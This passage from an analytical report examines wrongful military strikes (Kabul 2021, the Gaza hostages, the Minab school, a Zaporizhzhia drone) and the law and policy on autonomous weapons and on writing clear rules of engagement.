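| Black Hawks, 1994 | Wrongful fire | Required identification, but the pilots wrongly assumed that no friends were ahead | Failed: wrong IFF code and mistaken visual identification | Failed: the radar crew did not connect the contacts with the helicopters |
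| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Wrongful fire | Crew obeyed it; it allowed self-defence on the strength of a missile label | Failed: the software's missile criteria were too broad | Crew trusted the label, with about a minute to decide |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Wrongful fire | Allowed defence against ballistic missiles | Failed: the system took the jet for a missile | Failed: operators did not catch the error |
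| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Wrongful fire | Text not public; no published finding blames it | Failed: crew labelled jets as missiles while IFF and data links were faulty | Failed: the captain and his team missed signs that the jets were friendly |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Apparent wrongful fire | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Missed defence | Unknown | Unknown: the defenders may not have detected the drone | Unknown: they may have taken it for their own |

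## People, vehicles and buildings wrongly attacked on the ground

The crews who fired on the Airbus, the Tornado and the Super Hornets had only minutes to decide, and knew their targets mainly as symbols on a screen. People attacking targets on the ground often have more time or a clearer view. American drone operators watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours before destroying it in 2021, and Israeli soldiers in Gaza shot three men who were carrying a white flag in 2023. The school that American missiles hit in Iran in 2026 had been open for ten years. In all three cases the attacking side had evidence against firing, or could easily have obtained it, but people misread it or did not pass it on. Whoever launched a Russian drone that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may have meant to hit a civilian petrol station, so that strike may not have been a mistake of this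 sort.

### The Kabul drone strike, August 2021

A suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport on 26 August 2021, during the evacuation that followed the Taliban's capture of the city. US commanders expected another attack within days. Intelligence reports indicated that the local branch of Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul, and identified a compound that the group's planners might be using.

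On the morning of 29 August a white Corolla stopped at a place the military was watching, and drones followed it for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and spent the day running errands and driving colleagues. The team watching him saw a computer bag change hands and suspected explosives, because intelligence had linked a similar bag with the airport bombing. Later they saw him load containers into the car and suspected explosives again, but the containers held water for his family. Shortly before 5 p.m. he pulled into the courtyard of his home, and a drone fired a missile at the car, killing Ahmadi and nine relatives, seven of them children.

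Three days later General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". Reporters, mainly at The New York Times, then reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security cameras and interviews with his colleagues. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, admitted that the strike was a "tragic mistake". The military had cited a second explosion as proof that the car held a bomb, but a gas tank had probably caused it.

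Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and announced his findings in November 2021. He had played no part in the operation. He found no violation of the law of war, and attributed the deaths to "execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Those involved sincerely believed that the car was an imminent threat to the airport. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought a viewer who didn't know where to look could easily miss the child. The Pentagon later decided not to punish anyone.

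Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. It can mislead a team that watches someone for hours. Suppose, as a made-up example, that someone preparing a car bomb would load heavy containers on eight days in ten, and that an aid worker in a city with an unreliable water supply would do so on four. Seeing the containers should then only double the odds that the driver is a bomber, so odds of one to a thousand would become two to a thousand. Observers who already expect an attack tend to ask only whether a bomber would behave this way, not how often a harmless driver would. In eight hours of watching, the team in Kabul made many such weak observations but did not learn who employed the driver, which would have been much stronger evidence.

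The team fired because of what Ahmadi seemed to be doing, under the authority to defend American forces against an imminent attack. The main failure was in how the team read the evidence. If one member had been assigned to argue that Ahmadi was harmless, the team might have found the error in time. A rule requiring someone to establish who else was in the courtyard could also have stopped the strike. Stricter obedience to the rules would probably not have saved Ahmadi's family, though most of Said's report is classified and the public cannot tell exactly what the execution errors were. A different definition of "imminent" might not have helped either, because the team thought it was watching a bomb on its way to the airport.

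### Three hostages in Gaza, December 2023

Yotam Haim, Alon Shamriz and Samer Talalka had been captives in Gaza since Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. By mid-December they were no longer under guard and were hiding in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City where Israeli troops were fighting at close range. On 15 December they walked into the open without shirts, so that soldiers could see they carried no explosives, and one held up a stick with a white cloth on it. A soldier took them for a threat and opened fire. Two died at once, and the third ran back into a building.

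The Israeli army's inquiry, published on 28 December, found that commanders had then ordered the soldiers to hold their fire so that they could identify the third man. About 15 minutes later they heard him calling for help in Hebrew and told him to come towards them. When he did, two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a nearby tank shot him dead.

An Israeli military official told reporters the day after the shooting that it had broken the rules of engagement. The chief of the general staff, Herzi Halevi, wrote in the inquiry's conclusions that the soldiers should not have fired and that the shooting did not match the risk. He also found no malice and held that the soldiers had acted as well as they could, given how they understood the situation at the time. These judgements are compatible, because a soldier can break a rule through an honest mistake about the facts on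 which it depends.

The soldiers' expectations explain much of the mistake. Hamas fighters in the area wore civilian clothes, and the army said they had tried to lure troops into ambushes, in some cases with recordings of voices speaking Hebrew. Commanders had prepared their men for such tricks, but not for hostages who had escaped and were moving about on their own. Five days before the shooting, soldiers fighting near a building heard someone inside call for help in Hebrew and took it for a trap. A camera on an army dog recorded the hostages' voices during that fight, but nobody examined the recording until after they died. On 14 December a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building about 200 metres from where the hostages were later shot, but the army suspected a trap there too.

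If a soldier treats a white flag, a Hebrew voice and a written plea as likely tricks, harmless people have no way to show that they are harmless. The Patriot crews had a similar problem, because the missile label made an aircraft's silence look normal. But the soldiers in Shejaiya, unlike the Patriot crews, could have taken cover and told the men to stop, kneel and wait. That would have protected the soldiers from a suicide bomber at least as well as walking up to the bodies afterwards.

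The first two men would have lived if the soldiers had followed the existing rules, which did not allow them to shoot people who were surrendering. Obedience might not have saved the third man, because the soldiers who killed him did not know about the order to hold fire. Better reports could have saved all three. If the company had known about the signs on the building, its soldiers would have had reason to think that unarmed men with a flag might be hostages.

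Some soldiers there may not have understood the rules as army headquarters did. In a talk to troops soon after the shooting, Halevi told them that they also must not fire on Gazans who came out with a white flag to surrender, which suggests he was not sure they knew this. If troops in the district had come to treat any man of fighting age as a target, they were following a looser rule than the written one, and reports about hostages would have protected only hostages.

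### The school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in the south of the country. The school stood next to a naval complex of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of Iran's armed forces.

Most of what outsiders know about the Iran school strike comes from two investigations. A fact-finding mission for the United Nations Human Rights Council reported in September 2026. The Pentagon began its own inquiry in March but had not released its report by mid-October, when The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon's findings are known only through officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and other news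 organisations, so they deserve less confidence than a report others can examine.

The strike killed a little over 150 people, about 120 of them children. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). An early figure of 168 students and 14 teachers is higher than the later counts (ARY News, *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack*, 2026).

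The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. The United States had not formally accepted responsibility when the UN mission reported.

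#### How old the target data were

The information that marked the building as military was about ten years out of date. The school and the naval complex had once shared a compound, but a barrier and a separate entrance divided them in 2016, and the school has operated since then. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the Americans could have seen the change in commercial satellite images, which showed the dividing walls by 2017. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings.

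In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. The people who later prepared the strike therefore did not receive this information. Staff reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody corrected the database. Central Command drew up the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

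The pressure to hurry came from the plan of attack, not from anything about the building. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said this pace left less time to check each one. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and look for less dangerous ways to attack. Officials involved in the inquiry said no member of these teams had reviewed the Minab site.

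#### Whether artificial intelligence played a part

Artificial intelligence allegedly contributed to the error, but this has not been established. Central Command prepared targets with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir Technologies that combines information from many military and intelligence sources. People familiar with the Pentagon's review said that Maven cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites officials who told Bloomberg that some staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not do so before the strike.

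No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or that it chose the school as a target. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in them, and that nothing indicates its software was to blame. The company has since added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. This suggests that the software could have done more checking, but not that anyone had promised it would. If the anonymous officials are right, the staff had stopped doing a check because they thought a machine was doing it. The sailors on the Gettysburg made a similar mistake when they assumed that their IFF system was working.

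#### Mistake or war crime

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the mission concluded that the failure to update the database and to confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence". It held that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The murals, school signs and playground were visible in public sources before the attack.

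The mission also concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", because the missiles struck it more than once, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. This is compatible with the explanation that faulty targeting data led to the strike, although Truthout presents it as a challenge to that explanation. The planners may have aimed at the building because their database still listed it as military. Repeated hits rule out a stray missile but do not show that anyone knew children were inside.

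The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos. It is not a court, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal conviction requires. The United States did not answer the mission's letters. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the Human Rights Council and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The mission's finding of recklessness has therefore not been checked against the Pentagon's records, which would show what the planners knew.

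The Americans already had a better report, the analyst's note of 2019, which would have prevented this strike if they had used it. Better obedience to the law of armed conflict might also have prevented it. That law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to treat a building such as a school as civilian if there is doubt. The second duty did little here because a planner doesn't doubt a database entry that looks complete. The existing rule lacked a practical trigger for checking again, such as the age of the last check.

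The same mission examined another American strike that day, which hit a sports complex and a residential area in the town of Lamerd and killed 22 people. The strike used a missile that scatters tungsten pellets over a wide area, and the mission found the attack indiscriminate whatever its intended target. If that is right, accurate target data would not have been enough, because the weapon was unsuitable for a populated place.

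### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

Whether the 6 July drone strike on Zaporizhzhia was a mistake is a separate question from whether the drone counts as autonomous, which is discussed above. The New York Times published its investigation in August 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian experts found in the wreckage of this drone and others that struck the city.

These drones carried video cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. People must therefore have set its course before launch, and nobody could have redirected it or called it off if civilians came into view. It carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was not encrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course. They also examined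 its code, which they said showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

From this they inferred that people choose the station and the software picks out an object there, as described above. This drone did not get as far as picking out an object. The Insider reports that it failed to fly around a building near the station and exploded there. The dead were a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

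If the investigators are right, one person entered the petrol station as the drone's destination and others had trained the software on objects likely to be found there, so nobody mistook the station for something else. The drone failed to clear the building because of a navigation error. At Minab, by contrast, the planners apparently believed they were attacking a naval complex.

The Russians may instead have believed that the station was a lawful target, as a fuel depot can be if it supplies an army and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. The published accounts mention no evidence that it supplied Ukrainian forces. The operators may also have entered the wrong location, or the system may have strayed from its route. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and experimental equipment often fails.

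The evidence for a deliberate choice also comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, but the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The operators' intention is hardest to establish, because investigators can recover a route and a list of target types from a computer, but not the reason someone chose them.

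Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts consider the three deaths the first Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop", meaning that no person made the final decision to strike. The quoted phrase is accurate only for the last stage of the flight, because people had made the earlier choices.

If the choice was deliberate, the order itself was at fault, and neither a better threat report nor closer obedience would have prevented the deaths. There was no false report to correct, and a more obedient weapon would have hit the propane tanks. By the definition used so far, the strike might not count as wrongful fire, since the attackers' own rules may never have been meant to spare the station, but the law protects civilians whatever those rules allowed. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*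 argues that the gravest danger of autonomous weapons is that governments will deliberately use them against civilians. Zaporizhzhia may be an example, but there is too little public evidence to be sure. Better target recognition offers no protection against that danger, because it also helps an attacker who has chosen a civilian target.

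## What law and policy require of an autonomous weapon's orders

The law of armed conflict limits what an autonomous weapon's orders may permit. For example, attacking a petrol station that serves only civilians is unlawful even if the orders allow it. The law's most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept its central rules as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and consider it legally required.

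A soldier applies these rules to a target he can see, but someone drafting orders for an autonomous weapon has to apply them to targets that nobody has seen yet. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (first published in October 2025 and reissued that December) concludes that the user must therefore judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful.

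### The legal rules, applied before the encounter

The principle of distinction, in Articles 48, 51 and 52, allows attackers to aim only at military objectives, combatants and civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting. Article 52(2) makes an object a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, which a drafter can safely assume will not change in six hours. A civilian bus that an army has borrowed to carry troops contributes only by its use, and it becomes civilian again when the army gives it back, although it looks the same to a sensor. Unlike a soldier who can see who is on board, a weapon that recognises only the shape of a bus cannot obey an order to strike buses that carry troops.

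People's status can change even faster. Article 41 protects a fighter who surrenders or whose wounds leave him defenceless, and either can happen within seconds. According to the ICRC, states disagree even about the white flag, which France and Belgium treat as surrender and the United States and Canada treat as a request to talk. A man laying down his rifle and a man about to raise one may produce similar sensor readings. The soldiers in Shejaiya misjudged such signs even though they could see the men, so a drafter can hardly expect to describe in advance every form that surrender may take.

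Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) requires them, also in case of doubt, to presume that a school, a house or another object that normally serves civilians is not contributing to military action. States disagree about whether the presumption of civilian status binds states that have not joined the protocol, and about how much doubt triggers it. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption. Since July 2023 it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Britain joined the protocol, but declared that the rule on persons applied only to substantial doubt and did not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

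Because of the presumption, an order written in advance should name the evidence that must be present before the weapon fires, and treat a failed sensor or a partial match as a reason to hold fire. The air-defence status "weapons free" does the reverse by letting crews fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. A commander can probably reconcile that status with the presumption only if he has other reasons to believe no civilian aircraft are about, such as an airspace closure that airlines are obeying. Neither article gives a percentage, so someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

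The rule of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage vary with time and place. Destroying a radar may be worth far more an hour before an air raid than after it, and civilians may have moved in next to the radar in the meantime. A drafter cannot weigh harm against advantage for a strike whose circumstances are unknown, but he can confine the weapon to conditions in which even the worst strike he can reasonably foresee would be acceptable.

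Several states, including Britain, France and the United States, weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole. A commander could use this approach to justify a poor strike by a good one that the same weapon makes later. The ICRC accepts the approach for connected strikes, such as those on the radars of a single air-defence system, but holds that a commander must weigh unrelated strikes separately.

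The precautions in Article 57 also require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Because this last duty continues after launch, the ICRC concludes that instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves. Someone must watch the weapon and be able to stop it, or the weapon must have a reliable way to disarm itself. If only one of two suitable weapons can be recalled, Article 57 may require the attacker to use that one. The drone at Zaporizhzhia had no antenna through which anyone could have recalled it.

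Whether an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully depends heavily on the limits its orders place on time and area. Suppose a weapon searches for a certain type of missile launcher and mistakes one civilian lorry in 10,000 for it. In a small area where 50 lorries pass each hour, the weapon will inspect 25 of them in half an hour, and the chance that it strikes one by mistake is about one in 400. If the commander uses the same weapon, with the same software, for 20 hours in a larger area where 500 lorries pass each hour, it will inspect 10,000 and can be expected to strike about one by mistake.

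That calculation assumes the commander knows the error rate. A commander who uses the weapon without being able to predict what will trigger it breaks Article 51(4), which prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC compares such use to firing blind. Article 36 requires parties to the protocol to review the legality of every new weapon. In the ICRC's view, they must repeat the review if a software change affects which targets the weapon selects.

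### Directive 3000.09 and the memo of January 2026

American policy turns some of these demands into engineering requirements. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons (3000.09) requires developers to show through realistic testing that a system completes its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If the system cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing, so a drone with no radio link would have to end the engagement.

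The idea already appeared in a 1907 convention, which required certain sea mines to become harmless once the side that laid them lost control of them.

The requirement means that a drafter must express the commander's intention as limits the weapon can measure, such as a line on a map and a time on a clock. These limits protect against a weapon that leaves its permitted area or stays active too long, but not against a false entry in a target database, because a missile that hits a school at the planned place and time has kept within both limits. Jamming may also prevent a weapon from detecting that it has crossed the line.

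The directive also requires systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems under human supervision, such as guns that protect a crewed ship from missiles, are exempt from that extra review.

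In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a memo on artificial intelligence that gives priority to rapid adoption. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, argues in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgement. But a strategy memo can leave out a phrase without cancelling the directive that contains it. Human Rights Watch does not report that the Pentagon cancelled the directive, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a replacement. The directive therefore probably still stands, although the main evidence for this is the lack of any sign to the contrary.

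The change in contracts is clearer. In February the Pentagon rejected the terms of the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to allow the use of its products for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI accepted a new government requirement to permit "any lawful use". Under such a contract the supplier's own policy no longer adds a limit, so limits on use depend more on the law and on a directive that the Pentagon's leaders can amend.

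### What the Red Cross wants added

The ICRC argues that existing law already restricts autonomous weapons severely, but admits that states read the law differently and that it does not answer every question. The ICRC therefore wants a new treaty that would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could strike only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The treaty would also limit how long, how widely and how often these weapons could strike, and would require human supervisors who can switch them off.

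The ban on targeting people follows from the problem of surrender. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful strikes. It also fears that the police and armed groups would acquire them. It cites landmines as a precedent, regarding them as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. States restricted mines in 1980 and 1996, but most then concluded that restrictions were not enough. They banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, while anti-vehicle mines remained lawful.

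David Sharp, a military analyst who spoke to The Insider, points out that countries have begun to leave the 1997 landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. He argues that states which expect to fight will not give up an advantage that their enemies may keep. This casts doubt on whether a ban on autonomous weapons would last, but it does not address the ICRC's claim about surrender.

For now, a drafter should treat these proposals as cautious policy. An order that confines a weapon to warships in an empty stretch of sea will satisfy both the ICRC and most readings of current law. An order to strike military lorries on a public road would break the ICRC's proposed limits, and whether it was lawful would depend on who else uses the road.

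### What states agreed in September 2026

States have negotiated over autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted a non-binding report by consensus at a session that ran from 31 August to 4 September. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that the law of armed conflict applies, and calls for human judgement and control.

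The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put his understanding of the definition on record before the group adopted the report, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On his reading, a weapon is autonomous if people give it a category of targets and it works out for itself which objects to strike. A weapon seems to fall outside the definition if people have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation.

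The boundary matters for drafters. An officer who sends a weapon against "tanks in this valley" would be using an autonomous weapon, but one who sends it against a column of six tanks he has watched all morning might not be, even if software picks which tank to hit. The Zaporizhzhia strike would also be hard to classify on this test.

The text had been stronger in July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised that draft for its detailed measures on human control and for requiring tests in realistic and variable conditions. But the draft did not ban targeting people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, as earlier versions had. States weakened it further in the last hours of the talks. Austria's delegate later complained of "important paragraphs deleted" at the request of a few delegations, according to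 the automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement. The Insider relayed a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the United States and Russia had secured the removal of a requirement that a person check targets chosen by artificial intelligence before a strike.

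### The Geneva review conference, November 2026

The next question was whether to turn the September text into a treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules, and about 100 countries supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Although Ukraine is fighting a war with drones, it backed or was willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

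The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States instead proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law was sufficient, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. On the conference's opening day, Russia objected to letting the European Union and non-governmental organisations speak as observers and refused to approve the agenda.

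The convention works by consensus, so any one of these states could block a treaty mandate. The talks ended early on 21 November with a compromise, which Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* described as a softened agreement to keep talking. Government experts will spend two years developing an "instrument" and will recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution the month before. Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, as they did over landmines, but the main military powers would probably stay away.

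None of this changes what a drafter may lawfully order today. The same general law will govern orders written in 2027 as governed those written in 2025, along with any requirements that national policy adds.

### Whether a person must judge each attack

Removing the human check exposed the main legal dispute, which is whether a person must judge each attack. Supporters of this requirement start from Article 57, which is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They argue that only people can weigh civilian lives against a military advantage and answer for the result. Someone who approves a category of targets has not considered the particular bus or wounded man, and the duty to cancel an attack means little if nobody can notice that circumstances have changed. Some add that a person must remain free to refrain from a lawful shot, though this argument is more moral than legal.

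Opponents reply that no article requires a person to approve each strike at the moment of firing. Commanders have long used weapons against targets they could not see, including anti-vehicle mines, which remain lawful. On this view, a commander exercises judgement when he sets the target type, area and duration. In September, Türkiye said that the agreed references to human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant control, according to the United Nations transcript. Opponents also argue that if a ship's crew had to approve each shot at an incoming missile, they could fail to stop it, which is the failure the weapon exists to prevent.

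Much of what the law requires depends on what counts as one attack. If everything a weapon does after launch is a single attack, one judgement at launch covers it all. The ICRC instead treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, but holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. On that reading, a person must still make the judgement before launch, and it has to cover every strike that might follow. So even the ICRC does not read present law as requiring a person to approve each shot as it happens. It differs from the opponents mainly over how much a commander must know beforehand.

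The opponents have the better reading of the existing text, but their position depends on limits tight enough for a commander to make a meaningful judgement at launch. He can set such limits for a gun that defends a ship against missiles in open sea, but it is hard to see how he could for a weapon that hunts people in a city. Live approval does not guarantee a correct decision either. In 1988 the task force commander approved the Vincennes' request to fire, which was based on a mistake by the ship's crew. Where a drafter cannot set tight limits, he should leave the decision on each target to a person and give that person a way to check what the weapon reports.

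## Writing literal conditions for opening fire

A literal rule works only if two readers who see the same facts reach the same answer. "Fire at threatening vehicles" fails because one sentry may feel threatened by a car that another would wave through. Two sentries are much more likely to agree on "Fire at a vehicle that passes the red post after two loudspeaker warnings", since both can see the post and count the warnings.

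### The parts of a rule

A complete rule on opening fire states who may fire, at what class of target, where, for how long, on what evidence and with whose permission. It also states what to do if nobody can tell whether a condition is met. The Sanremo handbook's fill-in rules cover most of these.

The first part, who may fire, matters most when several countries work together. Cole and colleagues give a sample chart for a four-nation force stopping ships at sea. Only one nation's crews may board a ship that does not cooperate, so a commander could properly order those crews to board it but not the crews of the other three nations.

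The drafter must name a class of target that the reader can recognise. The handbook's rule for attacking hostile forces leaves blanks for the nation, group or vessel. "Members of the northern militia" would fill the blank for a group but would not help a soldier identify targets if the militia wears no uniform.

The handbook offers two versions of a rule on entering an area without permission. One permits deadly force against specified units that enter. The other permits it only if they also fail to leave when warned. The second version gives a lost pilot a chance to turn round, but the drafter still has to say how long the pilot has to do so.

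The rule on hostile forces has a blank for the area where it applies but not for how long, so it stays in force until someone cancels it. A drafter can add an expiry date. Alternatively, a senior commander can "retain" the rule, which means nobody may use it until that commander approves its use for a single case or for a set period, area or mission.

The handbook lists thirteen means of identifying a target, including sight, IFF, thermal imaging, intercepted signals and the track's origin and behaviour. The drafter chooses how many the unit needs and in what combination, and may bar information from a particular source. A rule requiring "any two" is easy to apply, but the same radar may supply both the track's behaviour and its match with a known flight path, so one faulty radar could satisfy the rule. The drafter should also say how old the evidence may be.

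Drafters most easily forget to say what to do when a condition is unknown. Cole and colleagues tell commanders to ask higher headquarters at once if a rule is unclear, but that won't help a sentry who has a car eight seconds away. Nearly all of the ten questions in their model checklist for planned attacks have a yes branch and a no branch, but none has a branch for "don't know". A planner who answers that they don't expect the attack to harm civilians goes straight to permission to attack, skipping the questions about precautions and warnings. Someone with no information about civilians could honestly give that answer. A safer checklist would include a question about what the planner has done to find out, and would stop the attack if the answer was nothing.

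### How military lawyers put a set of rules together

Under the Sanremo method, operations officers lead the drafting, with help from lawyers. The drafters start from the tasks in the mission order. Every set of rules must cover warnings, carrying weapons, and defending oneself, one's unit and other people, even if a rule is a ban. Missions that go beyond self-defence also need a rule on using force to accomplish the mission, and those in armed conflict need rules on hostile forces and neutrals. The drafters then look for existing rules that suit the environment and the task, and write new ones where nothing fits. Before seeking approval, they check whether the unit could carry out each task under the draft rules.

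That comparison can reveal a missing permission, but it doesn't show whether two people would interpret the draft the same way. To test this, a drafter can give two officers in separate rooms the draft and a dozen described encounters, then compare their answers.

Changes to the rules go out in numbered messages that repeat every rule in force, so a commander has to keep only the latest. These messages can easily contain mistakes. In the handbook's own sample, the opening paragraph authorises rule 20C, but the list below it authorises 20D. Rule 20C permits deadly force to accomplish the mission, while 20D permits it to counter force that interferes with the mission. On a real ship, two officers could read that message and disagree about what had changed.

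Soldiers usually carry a card that summarises the rules. The model card requires them to fire only aimed shots, which an instructor can check, and to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid injuring others, which calls for judgement. Part of the vagueness comes from the law. Carswell, a former military lawyer who became the ICRC's delegate to the American and Canadian armed forces, wrote that treaty and customary law does not translate easily into coherent rules of engagement. Officers still learn to write such rules from the Sanremo text, which the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2024) included in its course materials that year. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is another guide to writing them.

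### The case for literal rules

Legal theorists distinguish rules, which settle in advance what is allowed, from standards, which leave that decision until the case arises. "Drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard that the driver, and later a judge, must interpret. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. A rule therefore suits a checkpoint that stops 400 cars a day. Few drafters would work out in advance what to do about a hospital ship that has lost its markings, because such encounters are so rare.

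Literal rules are easier for armed forces to apply mainly because they take less time. A sentry with seven seconds to decide can check whether a car has passed a post, but can hardly weigh the driver's likely motives. Literal rules also help other people plan. An airline that knows which radio channel to answer on, and where, can keep its passengers out of danger, and a neighbouring unit can predict when the sentry will shoot.

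Literal rules are easier to teach because an instructor can stage an encounter and mark the answer right or wrong. They are easier to audit for the same reason. Investigators could use the Vincennes's tapes to determine whether the airliner was descending, but not whether it was "threatening".

Blame is a more mixed argument for literal rules. A soldier who followed a clear rule has some protection from people who judge him later with more time and better information, and the officer who wrote the rule has to answer for it. That is fairer than leaving a private to guess what "appropriate force" means and punishing him if he guesses wrong. But a soldier who feels protected by a rule may stop looking for signs that it doesn't fit the situation, and following the rule does not excuse an unlawful attack.

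The theory also explains why literal wording cannot remove all doubt. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy. Hart thought every general word has clear cases and doubtful ones. A better definition of "vehicle" could settle the case of the bicycle, but it would not solve a problem Lon Fuller had raised in 1958, in reply to an earlier version of the example. Fuller imagined veterans who want to put a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. Even a perfect definition would count the truck as a vehicle, yet banning it seems to miss the point of the rule.

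### A checkpoint rule, rewritten

*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) gives thirty rules for drones and ground robots that guard a simulated checkpoint with four gates. The first forbids "lethal or violent force unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". Almost every word in this strict-sounding rule needs a definition.

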